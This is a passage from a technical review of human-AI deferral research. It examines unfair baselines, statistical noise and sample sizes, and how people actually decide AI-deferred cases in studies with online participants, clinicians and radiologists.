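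Researchers also tend to tune their own method more than its rivals. The 2020 paper tried three values of α on its 200 generated datasets and reported the advantage for whichever did best. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tuned α on separate data for both joint losses. They also tuned the deferral cutoffs for their own method and for the confidence-threshold rule, but their description of the confidence-comparison rule includes no such cutoff.

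This could explain an odd result in the same benchmark. With a simulated expert who knew five CIFAR-10 classes, the confidence comparison scored 12.6 points lower than the threshold rule, even though a comparison should handle such uneven skill better. It probably did worse because the confidence estimates were poor or it lacked a tuned cutoff, not because the idea is weak.

Even rounding can make a baseline perform worse. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so a threshold can no longer separate those cases. With one accurate network on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of images. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic cut the average error on answered images from 3.48 to 0.95 per 1,000, although the classifier's answers stayed the same.

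More complex methods can perform poorly when researchers use them outside their intended setting. The methods of Okati and colleagues and of Madras and colleagues both did badly in tests that supplied single human answers instead of the probabilities they were designed to use. Outperforming them in such tests is weak evidence about how they would perform with the intended data.

### What a fair baseline requires

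A fair confidence comparison should have the same pretrained network and the same human answers as the joint method, including any predicted ones. It also needs calibrated probabilities and a tuned cutoff τ, so that it defers a case when

estimated human accuracy − classifier's confidence > τ

If the classifier's confidence is uniformly 10 points too high, setting τ to −10 points corrects the error. Tuning τ requires only some separate cases with known answers, not retraining.

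The methods being compared should get the same amount of tuning. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) searched for settings and thresholds for SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers in the same way as for its own method. The 2023 benchmark used one learning rate for every method, but a rate that suits one loss may not suit another.

Studies should also include the simple threshold, the AI alone and the human alone, and compare methods at the same coverage or with the same penalty for asking the human. For the X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with calibrated baselines at every level of coverage. Joint training still did better with their simulated radiologist, so its advantage there is more convincing than the one on CIFAR-10H.

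The AUROC of confidence scores can also mislead, because a method can raise it by making the classifier worse in ways that are easy to detect. ConfidNet beat softmax with dropout on AUROC for both CIFAR datasets but made more errors on the images it answered, because dropout had improved the classifier itself. For a human-AI team, counting the errors in the final decisions guards against this problem.

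To find out which part of a jointly trained system produced a gain, researchers can replace its router with a tuned confidence comparison and use the same kind of comparison with an ordinary classifier. If the team with the jointly trained classifier still performs better, that classifier produced at least some of the gain. If its standalone accuracy also rose, training may simply have produced a better classifier, but if that accuracy fell while the team improved, the classifier probably adapted to the human.

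## Are the reported differences larger than the noise?

On real people's recorded labels, new deferral methods typically differ from the strongest competing methods by less than half a point. Even when the baseline is fair, most test sets are too small to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

### Effect sizes in nine papers

The table covers nine papers from 2022 to 2026, six from the last two years. Seven train a system to defer. The earliest is *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* by Verma and Nalisnick (2022), which gives each possible answer, and the option to defer, its own yes-or-no score. The other two, a paper by Xu and colleagues and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), combine human and AI answers using the AI's confidence, and are useful here because they include significance tests. The nine are not a systematic sample, so they give only a rough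 idea of typical results.

The strongest rival is the best alternative in the same test, which may be the AI alone.

| Paper | Task | Who takes the deferred cases | Strongest rival | Gain in points | Runs | Error bars or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Nalisnick (2022) | CIFAR-10 | Simulated expert | Mozannar and Sontag's loss | "Modest", shown as a curve | 6 | Not given as numbers |
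| Mozannar and colleagues (2023) | CIFAR-10 | Simulated expert | Best of six methods | 0.8 on average, 2.8 at most | 5 | Not given as numbers |
| Mozannar and colleagues (2023) | Nine real tasks | Recorded labels | Best of six methods | −0.3 on average | 5 | None in the main results |
| Mao and colleagues (2024) | Tweets, COMPAS, CIFAR-10H | Recorded labels | Best of four losses | 0.02 to 0.16 | 3 | Standard deviations |
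| Ramgolam and colleagues (2025) | Three image tasks | Simulated experts | One system for all experts | 1.3 to 3.0 | Not stated | None |
| *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) | Rating task | Human raters | AI alone | Odds of a correct answer 1.5 times as high | One evaluation set | p = 0.012 |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | Eight question sets | Recorded answers | AI alone | 0.4 | One test set | Tests on the 122 least certain questions |
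| *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) | Photographs and medical images | Larger networks | Several routing rules | About 0 on clean data | 11 | Standard deviations on curves |
| Dang and colleagues (2026) | News stories, CIFAR-10H | Simulated experts, altered labels | Confidence threshold | Shown as curves | 5 | Standard deviations on curves |
| Montreuil and colleagues (2026) | CIFAR-10 | Simulated experts | AI alone | 0.8 to 1.1 | 4 | Standard deviations |
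| Montreuil and colleagues (2026) | CIFAR-10H | Recorded labels | Best of five losses | 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | Standard deviations |

Where the papers give numbers, the gains with simulated experts are about 1 to 3 points. With recorded labels, they range from slightly below zero to half a point. None of the seven deferral papers reports a significance test alongside its main accuracy results.

In Montreuil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the strongest baseline was a classifier that never deferred. It was more accurate than all five deferral methods the paper compared with its own, whether they had 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts to choose from.

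### Where the noise comes from

Training the same network twice gives slightly different results because the starting weights and the order of the training cases are random. Researchers measure this variation by repeating the training with different random seeds. On CIFAR-10H, Montreuil and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.5 points in team accuracy over three seeds.

The random split into training and test cases can matter more. Mao and colleagues reran three of the losses from the 2023 benchmark on tweets, COMPAS and CIFAR-10H, with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The nine accuracies differed from the 2023 results by an average of 0.6 points. The largest change was on COMPAS, where Verma and Nalisnick's loss fell from 68.2%, the best result in 2023, to 66.3%. The new losses beat their strongest rivals by at most 0.16 points, much less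 than the average change between the two papers.

When recorded labels stand in for the human, chance also determines whose answers are used. Montreuil and colleagues first held one random draw of the CIFAR-10H answers fixed. With 20 annotators, the classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax had a standalone accuracy of 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three seeds. That spread reflects only differences between training runs, so they repeated the test with four other draws.

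Tuning also adds noise. In the 2023 benchmark, Mozannar and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on separate validation cases. COMPAS had only about 100 of these cases, so one defendant could change the validation score by about a percentage point and change which version was kept.

### Standard errors for the 2023 benchmark

The test cases are themselves a sample. A different 200 defendants would have given a different accuracy, even with exactly the same trained system. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling error:

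standard error = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of test cases. For COMPAS, p is 0.67 and n is about 200, which gives 3.3 points. The table applies the formula to one test set for each real task in the benchmark.

| Task | Test cases | Accuracy with the realizable loss | Standard error | Lead over the better confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 200 | 67.0% | 3.3 | −0.8 |
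| CIFAR-10H | 2,000 | 96.9% | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Hate speech | 5,000 | 92.4% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 240 | 91.2% | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 240 | 86.5% | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 240 | 80.2% | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 240 | 75.5% | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 800 | 97.6% | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 800 | 91.3% | 1.0 | +0.8 |

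Every lead is smaller than one standard error. The benchmark averaged five random splits, which reduces the noise, but the five test sets overlap because they come from the same pool of cases. If a case gets the same result each time it appears, averaging reduces the standard errors to about 60% of those in the table. The standard error for COMPAS would still be 2 points.

Many papers instead train several times and test every version on the same cases. The spread between those runs leaves out the luck of the test set, which all the runs share. Suppose five versions of a system average 96.9% on the same 2,000 images, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between versions. The standard error over seeds is 0.2/√5, or 0.09 points. But if the test set happens to contain unusually easy images, all five scores will be too high. Adding the two sources gives

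√(0.09² + 0.39²) = 0.40 points

The true uncertainty is more than four times the estimate based on variation between random seeds. Training 100 versions of the model would reduce it only to 0.39, whereas testing on four times as many images would roughly halve it.

A standard deviation from three runs is also a poor estimate. If the results follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one.

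### Comparing two systems on the same cases

The standard errors above apply to one system's accuracy. When two systems decide the same cases, much of the noise cancels out of the difference between their accuracies, because an easy test set raises both. That difference depends only on the cases that one system gets right and the other gets wrong.

McNemar's test uses just those cases. If b is the number that only the new system gets right and c the number that only the old one gets right, the test calculates

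z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose the new system gets 20 more of 2,000 images right, a lead of one point. If only the new system is right on 60 images and only the old one is right on 40, z is 2.0, which is just significant. If those counts are 110 and 90, the lead is the same but z is only 1.4. To run this test, readers therefore need to know how often the systems disagreed, as well as their accuracies.

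A lead can be too small to be significant whatever the pattern of disagreements. When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test treats each one as a coin toss. Five wins and no losses would happen by chance 6% of the time, counting both directions, and six wins and no losses 3% of the time, so a lead of fewer than six cases can't be significant at the 5% level. Six cases are 3 points on the COMPAS test set, 2.5 on ImageNet-16H, 0.75 on the X-rays and 0.3 on CIFAR-10H. On a single split, seven of the nine leads in the table are too small to be significant. So is the four-question lead of Xu and colleagues' best combination over GPT-5-mini.

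Mao and colleagues' leads look even smaller as counts. Over three runs, they come to about 1 defendant in 600, 3 images in 6,000 and 3 tweets in 15,000.

By contrast, the 0.8-point lead over the AI alone in Montreuil and colleagues' test with eight simulated experts is probably real, because it is about seven times the standard error across seeds. It would also be more than three times the standard error from the choice of images if the two systems disagreed on 5% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

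McNemar's test compares two trained systems, so researchers who want to compare training methods also need to repeat the training. Mixed-effects models can account for several sources of variation at once by giving each case its own difficulty. *Human-AI Complementarity* uses one to compare a human-AI combination with the AI alone. The odds of a correct rating were about 1.5 times as high with the combination, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.1. If the AI alone has an 80% chance of rating a case correctly, the combination has about an 86% chance, with an interval of 81% to 89%.

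Xu and colleagues used the same kind of model on the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. The AI's odds of answering correctly were 1.03 times the humans' odds, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 1.68. For a question that people get right half the time, that interval corresponds to a 39% to 63% chance that the AI gets it right.

The choice of cases matters in live studies too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) criticises comparisons of human-AI teams that treat the set of questions as fixed. In the experiments it reanalyses, the AI was wrong on only 23 questions, so any conclusion about how people handle its mistakes rests on those 23, however many people took part. The paper instead recalculates the results many times with random weights on the questions. It weights the questions the AI got right separately from those it got wrong, so the AI's accuracy stays the same.

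### How many cases would be enough?

Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size at the 5% level. For two systems tested on the same cases, the number needed is approximately

n = 7.85 · d / g²

Detecting a true accuracy difference of g between two systems takes about n = 7.85d/g² cases, where d is the share of cases on which exactly one system is right. The factor 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)², the values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. If exactly one system is right on 5% of cases, detecting a one-point gain takes 7.85 × 0.05 / 0.01², or about 3,900 cases.

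| True gain | Systems differ on 2% of cases | On 5% | On 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 1,600 | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 0.5 points | 6,300 | 15,700 | 31,400 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Detecting a gain of 0.2 points with 5% disagreement would require about 98,000 images, nearly ten times as many as CIFAR-10H contains. The 2023 benchmark used 2,000 test images, enough to reliably detect a gain of about 1.4 points or more. On COMPAS, if two systems differed on 10% of defendants, the gain would have to be about 6 points to be detected reliably.

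A live user study has to allow for differences between people as well. Suppose one group works with a standard AI and another with a team-trained one, and individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 · 7.85 · s² / g²

where s is the standard deviation and g the gain, both in points. For a one-point gain, that is 2 × 7.85 × 100, or 1,570 people per group. A two-point gain would take about 390 per group and a five-point gain about 63. A spread of 10 points isn't unusual for a short test. If everyone had exactly a 75% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 6 points.

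Having each person work under both conditions removes stable differences in skill from the comparison. If individual changes between conditions also have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a one-point gain takes about 785 people in total instead of 3,140.

Specialists are much harder to recruit in such numbers. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compares eight or nine people's results with and without an AI. Its analysis includes an exact test, which assumes that if the AI made no difference, each person's change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. With eight people there are 256 possible patterns of gains and losses, and the test counts how many give an average change at least as large as the real one. The test works for small groups, but it can't make a small study sensitive to small effects. With eight people and the 10-point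 spread above, a study would have 80% power only for changes of about 12 points or more.

### Reporting choices that flatter a result

A deferral system can trade accuracy against coverage, so researchers can plot its accuracy at every level of coverage and report the peak. Choosing that peak on the test set partly selects for luck. As a rough guide, if five equally good settings had independent errors of 0.4 points each, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.5 points better than it is. Neighbouring settings share most of their decisions, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it can still exceed the differences in the table of papers. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning their own method's cutoff on validation data and plotting the full curves on test data.

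Choosing among versions of a method has a similar effect. Mao and colleagues tested two versions of their new loss. One had the highest accuracy on tweets and CIFAR-10H, and the other on COMPAS. Averaged over all three tasks, the versions scored 85.06% and 85.12%, while an earlier loss from the same group scored 85.16%. Taking the best of four rival methods on each task is also selective, but it favors the rivals. Choosing one version and one main rival in advance would avoid both biases.

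Some measures improve without any benefit to the team. Accepted accuracy counts only the cases the classifier keeps, so a system can raise it by keeping easier ones. In Mao and colleagues' tests on COMPAS, accepted accuracy ranged from 63.2% to 76.3% depending on the loss function, while team accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 66.8%.

The choice of comparison can matter even more. Ramgolam and colleagues highlight gains of 12.5 and 12.8 points over the classifier alone on CIFAR-10 for two versions of their system. A simpler system that didn't distinguish between experts gained 9.5 points, so adapting to each expert added only about 3.

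Testing many ideas also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. *Human-AI Complementarity* compares nine experiments with an unassisted baseline, and only one form of assistance, search results with evidence, significantly improved people's accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Holm correction, which Xu and colleagues used, accounts for this by requiring the smallest of nine p-values to be below 0.0056.

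Error bars can also mislead, because papers use different kinds. The bars in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* show one standard deviation over 11 runs. Standard-error bars for the same results would be less than a third as long, so the methods would look more clearly separated.

A count of wins doesn't show how large they are. A method that beats its rival by 0.1 points on eight tasks and loses by 2 points on a ninth does significantly better in a simple test of wins and losses (p = 0.04), but its average accuracy is lower. Montreuil and colleagues report that their loss function beat an extended version of Mozannar and Sontag's in all 36 comparisons on a set of clothing images. Those comparisons combine four seeds, three groups of simulated experts and three network designs on a single dataset, so they are far from independent. However, the lowest average accuracy with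 the new loss function was 95.4%, and the highest with the old one was 93.5%.

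## Do people decide deferred cases as their past labels predict?

Tests on recorded labels assume that a person would answer a deferred case exactly as someone answered it earlier, when no AI was choosing the cases. If people answer differently, even a statistically significant gain can disappear in practice.

Small differences between how people decide deferred cases and what their past labels predict can matter. Suppose a router sends 1,000 of 3,000 scans to a radiologist who is 85% accurate on those scans in the records but 82% accurate when working with the system. The radiologist would make 180 errors on those scans, rather than the 150 expected from the records.

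| | AI alone | Team, recorded answers | Team, live answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 2,000 scans the AI keeps | 1,880 | 1,880 | 1,880 |
| Right on the 1,000 deferred scans | 820 | 850 | 820 |
| Accuracy on all 3,000 | 90% | 91% | 90% |

The 3-point drop in the radiologist's accuracy cancels the team's 1-point gain. In general,

change in team accuracy = share of cases deferred × change in human accuracy on those cases

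At the same rate of deferral, a 1.5-point drop in human accuracy would cancel a half-point gain, which is about the most that new methods have achieved over the strongest competing methods on real people's labels. If human accuracy rose instead, the offline test would understate the gain.

If two methods defer the same share of cases, a change in human accuracy affects both about equally, so the difference between them changes less. But in Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-100 tests, joint training deferred a share of images about 15 percentage points larger than the confidence comparison did, so a 3-point drop in the expert's accuracy would have cut joint training's lead by about 0.45 points.

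### Telling people that the AI deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether the message that comes with a deferred case changes people's answers. They asked 198 online participants to look for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Their system deferred about 1% of images, and the AI was right on only 57.7% of those.

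Each participant judged 80 deferred images, 20 with each of four messages. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they took the message as a sign that the image was difficult, but the study had no timing data to check this.

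Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points. When people saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on images the AI got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already tended to answer correctly on their own when the AI was right, so seeing its prediction changed fewer of their answers.

A 3.5-point change in human accuracy moves team accuracy by less than 0.04 points if the system defers 1% of cases, and by more than one point if it defers a third. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same messages to help or hurt in every task. Their condition without a message also differs from ordinary labelling, because participants knew that an AI was involved and saw the other messages in between.

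### Knowing and not knowing about delegation

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that telling people an AI had chosen their cases had almost no effect. Each of the 196 online participants classified 20 distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' set. The AI chose which photographs to delegate using a confidence comparison trained on recorded labels.

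| Group | Photographs | Knew about the delegation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Delegated by the AI | Yes | 84.5% |
| Hidden delegation | Delegated by the AI | No | 83.7% |
| Human alone | Random selection | No delegation | 67.1% |

Only a comparison of the two delegation groups can show whether knowing about the delegation matters, and the 0.8-point difference between them is not significant (p = 0.93). But if the groups were about the same size, the 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +5 points, so the study can't rule out a drop large enough to cancel the gain in the scan example.

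The human-alone group saw different photographs, so its much lower accuracy doesn't show that delegation made people better at the same task. The router had delegated photographs that suited people, and the AI would have been right on only 60% of them. Hemmer and colleagues calculated a team accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. These figures imply that the AI delegated about 17% of the photographs.

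Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the higher accuracy to self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can do the task. It averaged about 5.3 out of 7 in the delegation groups and 4.6 in the human-alone group. However, participants rated their confidence after finishing, so photographs that suited them could have raised both their accuracy and their confidence.

A fuller test would add a group that sees the delegated photographs mixed with ones that were not delegated. Comparing this group with the hidden-delegation group would show whether people answer differently when every photograph they see is a delegated one.

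Who delegates may also matter. In experiments by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*), team performance improved when the AI delegated work to people but not when people delegated to the AI.

### Clinicians who knew that a prediction was missing

The most direct test of the assumption is *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), in which 259 clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of the three, and each condition had its own treatment.

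Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the same predictions, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong one and a few correct ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold a prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
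|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians failed to give 42% of the needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked without AI (p < 0.05). Their overall accuracy was also 7 points lower, though that difference was not significant. An offline test would treat their performance as the same in both cases.

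Clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition before they could continue. Some may still have taken it to mean that the patient didn't, or the visible predictions may have drawn attention to other diagnoses. The share of needed treatments that clinicians did not give rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness or practice could also explain some of the change.

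### A different stream of cases

Deferral also changes which cases people see, and how many. A router that keeps the easy cases leaves people with a harder mix, which could make them more careful or tire them faster. But they also see fewer cases, which might tire them less. Fatigue could matter, since the radiologists in the study that Mou and colleagues cite became less accurate over a single morning. The three experiments above can't show whether deferral increases or reduces fatigue overall, because participants judged only 80, 20 and 9 cases.

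Deferral also changes the share of positive cases. About 30% of the Serengeti photographs contain an animal, compared with 46% of the deferred ones. In medicine, a similar change could alter the right answer to the same evidence. Suppose 1% of all scans show disease but 10% of deferred scans do, and a faint shadow is five times as likely on a diseased scan as on a healthy one. Among all scans, one with that shadow has a 5% chance of showing disease; among deferred scans, the chance is 36%. A radiologist who adjusts to this will call more deferred scans positive than their past labels predict.

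Harder cases also take longer, so the share of cases deferred can be a poor measure of workload. Bondi and colleagues estimated that their system would cut human review from 302 hours a month to about 3. The 302-hour figure assumes ten seconds for every image, but they also estimated that easy images take one second. If easy images were counted at one second each, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, and deferral would save roughly 91% of the time instead of 99%.

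People may also put in less effort as the AI improves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that a more reliable AI can make it harder to motivate people to stay vigilant. It also cites an analysis by Lu and Tomlin in which managers put less effort into their own forecasts once they had a machine's prediction.

### How radiologists used AI predictions

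Some systems can also show the AI's prediction to the person who receives a case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists to study when this helps. The radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The average judgment of five chest specialists served as the correct answer.

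The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

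To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the evidence:

log(final odds) = b · (evidence from the AI) + d · log(radiologist's own odds)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is with the disease than without it. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks disease is 50% likely, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely with the disease as without it. The correct answer is 90%, but with these weights the radiologist would say 64%.

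In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both are based on the same X-ray. This can move their estimates in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, but combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated from the AI's prediction whether each case should go to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They priced a reading at $10 and used the radiologists' own decisions to estimate how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without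 seeing the AI's prediction. The assignment with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 per patient in reading costs compared with having radiologists read every case.

If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The best division of work therefore depends on how people use the AI, and training could change it.

This calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave the same way if a router chose their cases, because no router had selected the X-rays they read. Agarwal and colleagues caution that a real system might change how difficult radiologists expect their cases to be, or lead them to respond strategically.

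### Estimating the effect of deferral from live records

Once a system is in use, researchers can estimate from its records whether deferral is helping. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this, one for when the AI's answers to deferred cases are available and one for when they aren't.

If they are, the average effect of deferral on the deferred cases is

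human accuracy on deferred cases − AI accuracy on the same cases

In the scan example, the recorded answers give an effect of 85% − 82% = 3 points, which becomes a 1-point gain for the team because one-third of scans are deferred. The live answers give an effect of zero, a loss that replaying the recorded labels would miss.

When the AI's answers to deferred cases aren't available, for example because the system's owner won't share them with an auditor, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of the router's cutoff. Suppose people are right on 80% of the cases that the router only just defers, and the AI is right on 84% of those it only just keeps. If people's accuracy and the AI's accuracy each change smoothly across the cutoff, deferring borderline cases lowers accuracy on them by about 4 points, and the system should defer less. The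 method can't measure the effect of deferring cases far from the cutoff.

Palomba and colleagues tried both methods on one synthetic and four real datasets, using recorded labels. On CIFAR-10H, deferring the 10% of images that the router ranked highest raised accuracy on those images by 26.5 points, while deferring every image raised overall accuracy by only 1.9 points. On galaxy images, deferring more than 30% of cases lowered accuracy on those cases, and deferring 10% or 20% did not significantly raise it. In one set of X-rays, deferral significantly improved accuracy for men but not for women. With the regression discontinuity, they found few significant effects on real data, partly because the test sets were small.

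Both methods assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the result on another. Fatigue and learning break this assumption. For example, a radiologist may read a tenth difficult scan less accurately because of the previous nine. Comparing the human with the AI also doesn't show how the same person would have answered without the system. Palomba and colleagues leave the effect of deferral on human behavior to future work.

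### Changes with repeated use

Measuring how behavior changes over time requires an experiment that varies how long people have worked with the AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They recommend measuring four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a trial has these results in its tenth week:

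| Experience with the AI | Accuracy in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Has it for the first time | 84% |
| Has had it throughout | 81% |
| Had it until this week | 77% |

The immediate effect is the 4-point gain for first-time users. The habituation effect is −3 points, because long-term users do 3 points worse than first-time users. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 1 point over never having the AI. The skilling effect is also −3 points, because people who lose the AI do 3 points worse than those who never had it. A trial that tested only first-time users would find four times the gain that long-term users get.

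Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four. It randomly assigns people to have the AI throughout, never have it, start using it partway through, or stop using it partway through, with the starts and stops at different times. This design needs many participants, so a small trial may do better to compare only people who always have the AI with people who never do.

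They warn against randomising each decision separately when people's behavior may change as they use the AI. With that design, the same person works with the AI on some cases and without it on others, and habits formed on the assisted cases can affect the unassisted ones. In their examples, this biases the estimated effect of giving someone the AI for every decision.

Wang and Baiocchi designed their trial for advice systems, but a similar trial could test deferral by varying when people switch from an ordinary stream of cases to deferred ones. The router would have to stay fixed during the trial, because retraining it would change which cases people receive.

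## How large are the gains in live user studies?

A live study can show a gain even when the AI model stays fixed, because researchers can change which decisions go to the person or what help the person sees. To measure what a team-utility objective adds, they have to retrain the model with that objective and compare it with an ordinary one, using real people. Two experiments with a total of 2,400 participants left the model unchanged.

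### How many decisions to hand over

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, asked 800 online participants to match patients to appointments in a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients and ten half-day slots with two places each, and the goal was for as many patients as possible to turn up. Their system, CoMatch, places the patients it is most confident about and leaves the other b to the participant. Participants saw only those b patients and had two minutes to place them. Each participant completed eight tasks, with b ranging from 5 to 20, for a total of 6,400 tasks, or about 400 for each value of b.

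CoMatch searches for the best b with a bandit algorithm, which tries different values and gradually favors the ones that work. In each round, it picks the value of b with the highest

average result so far + √(2 · log T / number of times tried)

where T is the planned number of rounds. The second term is large for values that the algorithm has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran the algorithm after the experiment, drawing on matchings that participants had already made. The people had really placed the patients that CoMatch left them, but no participant worked with a system that was still learning.

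The best value was b = 18, so the algorithm placed two patients and the person placed the rest. This division did better than either the algorithm or the people alone, though Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues show the size of the gain only in plotted curves.

The researchers gave participants much better information than the algorithm had. Participants saw a color chart of how likely each patient was to attend each slot, while the algorithm had only the patient's group, one of three, and the average for that group. In one group, for example, the average chance of attending on Monday morning was 40%, but most patients were either very likely or very unlikely to come. This imitates a hospital where staff know things that are missing from the records. But a computer with the participants' chart could have found the best matching without human help, so the experiment mainly measures the value of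 the missing information.

The time limit also affected the result. Participants left more patients unplaced as b rose, and the researchers assigned those patients at random. Among participants who finished every task, placing all 20 patients gave a nearly optimal result. The best b was 20 for the top-scoring 40% of participants, 15 for the middle 20% and 18 for the bottom 40%. When the researchers instead left unplaced patients without an appointment, the best b for the bottom 40% fell to 10.

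CoMatch guarantees complementarity only in the sense that its best setting of b does at least as well on average as either the algorithm or the person alone. This holds because both are among the options, at b = 0 and b = 20. Any system that includes both options has the same guarantee, however its model was trained.

Hemmer and colleagues' delegation experiment, in which the team also beat the AI alone, is another test of routing with a fixed classifier.

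### Narrowing a person's choices

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which an AI removes some of the options and the person chooses from the rest at every step. The study's 1,600 online participants played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire on a map of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out one burning square, and the fire may then spread from the others. An AI already trained to play the game scores each burning square, and the system blocks those with low scores.

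A number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how far a square's score can fall below the best one before the system blocks it. At ε = 1 the player can choose any burning square, and near 0 only the AI's first choice remains. The researchers tested about 45 values.

At the best setting, people using the system earned 29.65% more reward than people playing freely and 2.31% more than the AI playing alone (p = 0.01). The game subtracts a point for every square that catches fire, so these percentages are roughly reductions in the number of squares lost. If people playing freely lost 50 squares per game, the AI alone would lose about 36 and people using the system about 35. The AI alone would therefore achieve about 94% of the system's improvement over people playing freely.

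The p-value doesn't account for picking the best setting from so many. But Straitouri and colleagues found that players beat the AI at several settings, so luck is a less likely explanation. The small gain over the AI is still notable because unaided players did much worse than the AI. Straitouri and colleagues caution that they tested only one toy task.

### Choosing which help to show

A system can also decide what help to give each person on each question. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, by Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, describes Modiste, a tool that learns this while the person works. One version finds similar questions the person has already answered and calculates the person's error rate on them with each kind of help. It usually offers the kind with the lowest error rate but sometimes tries the others.

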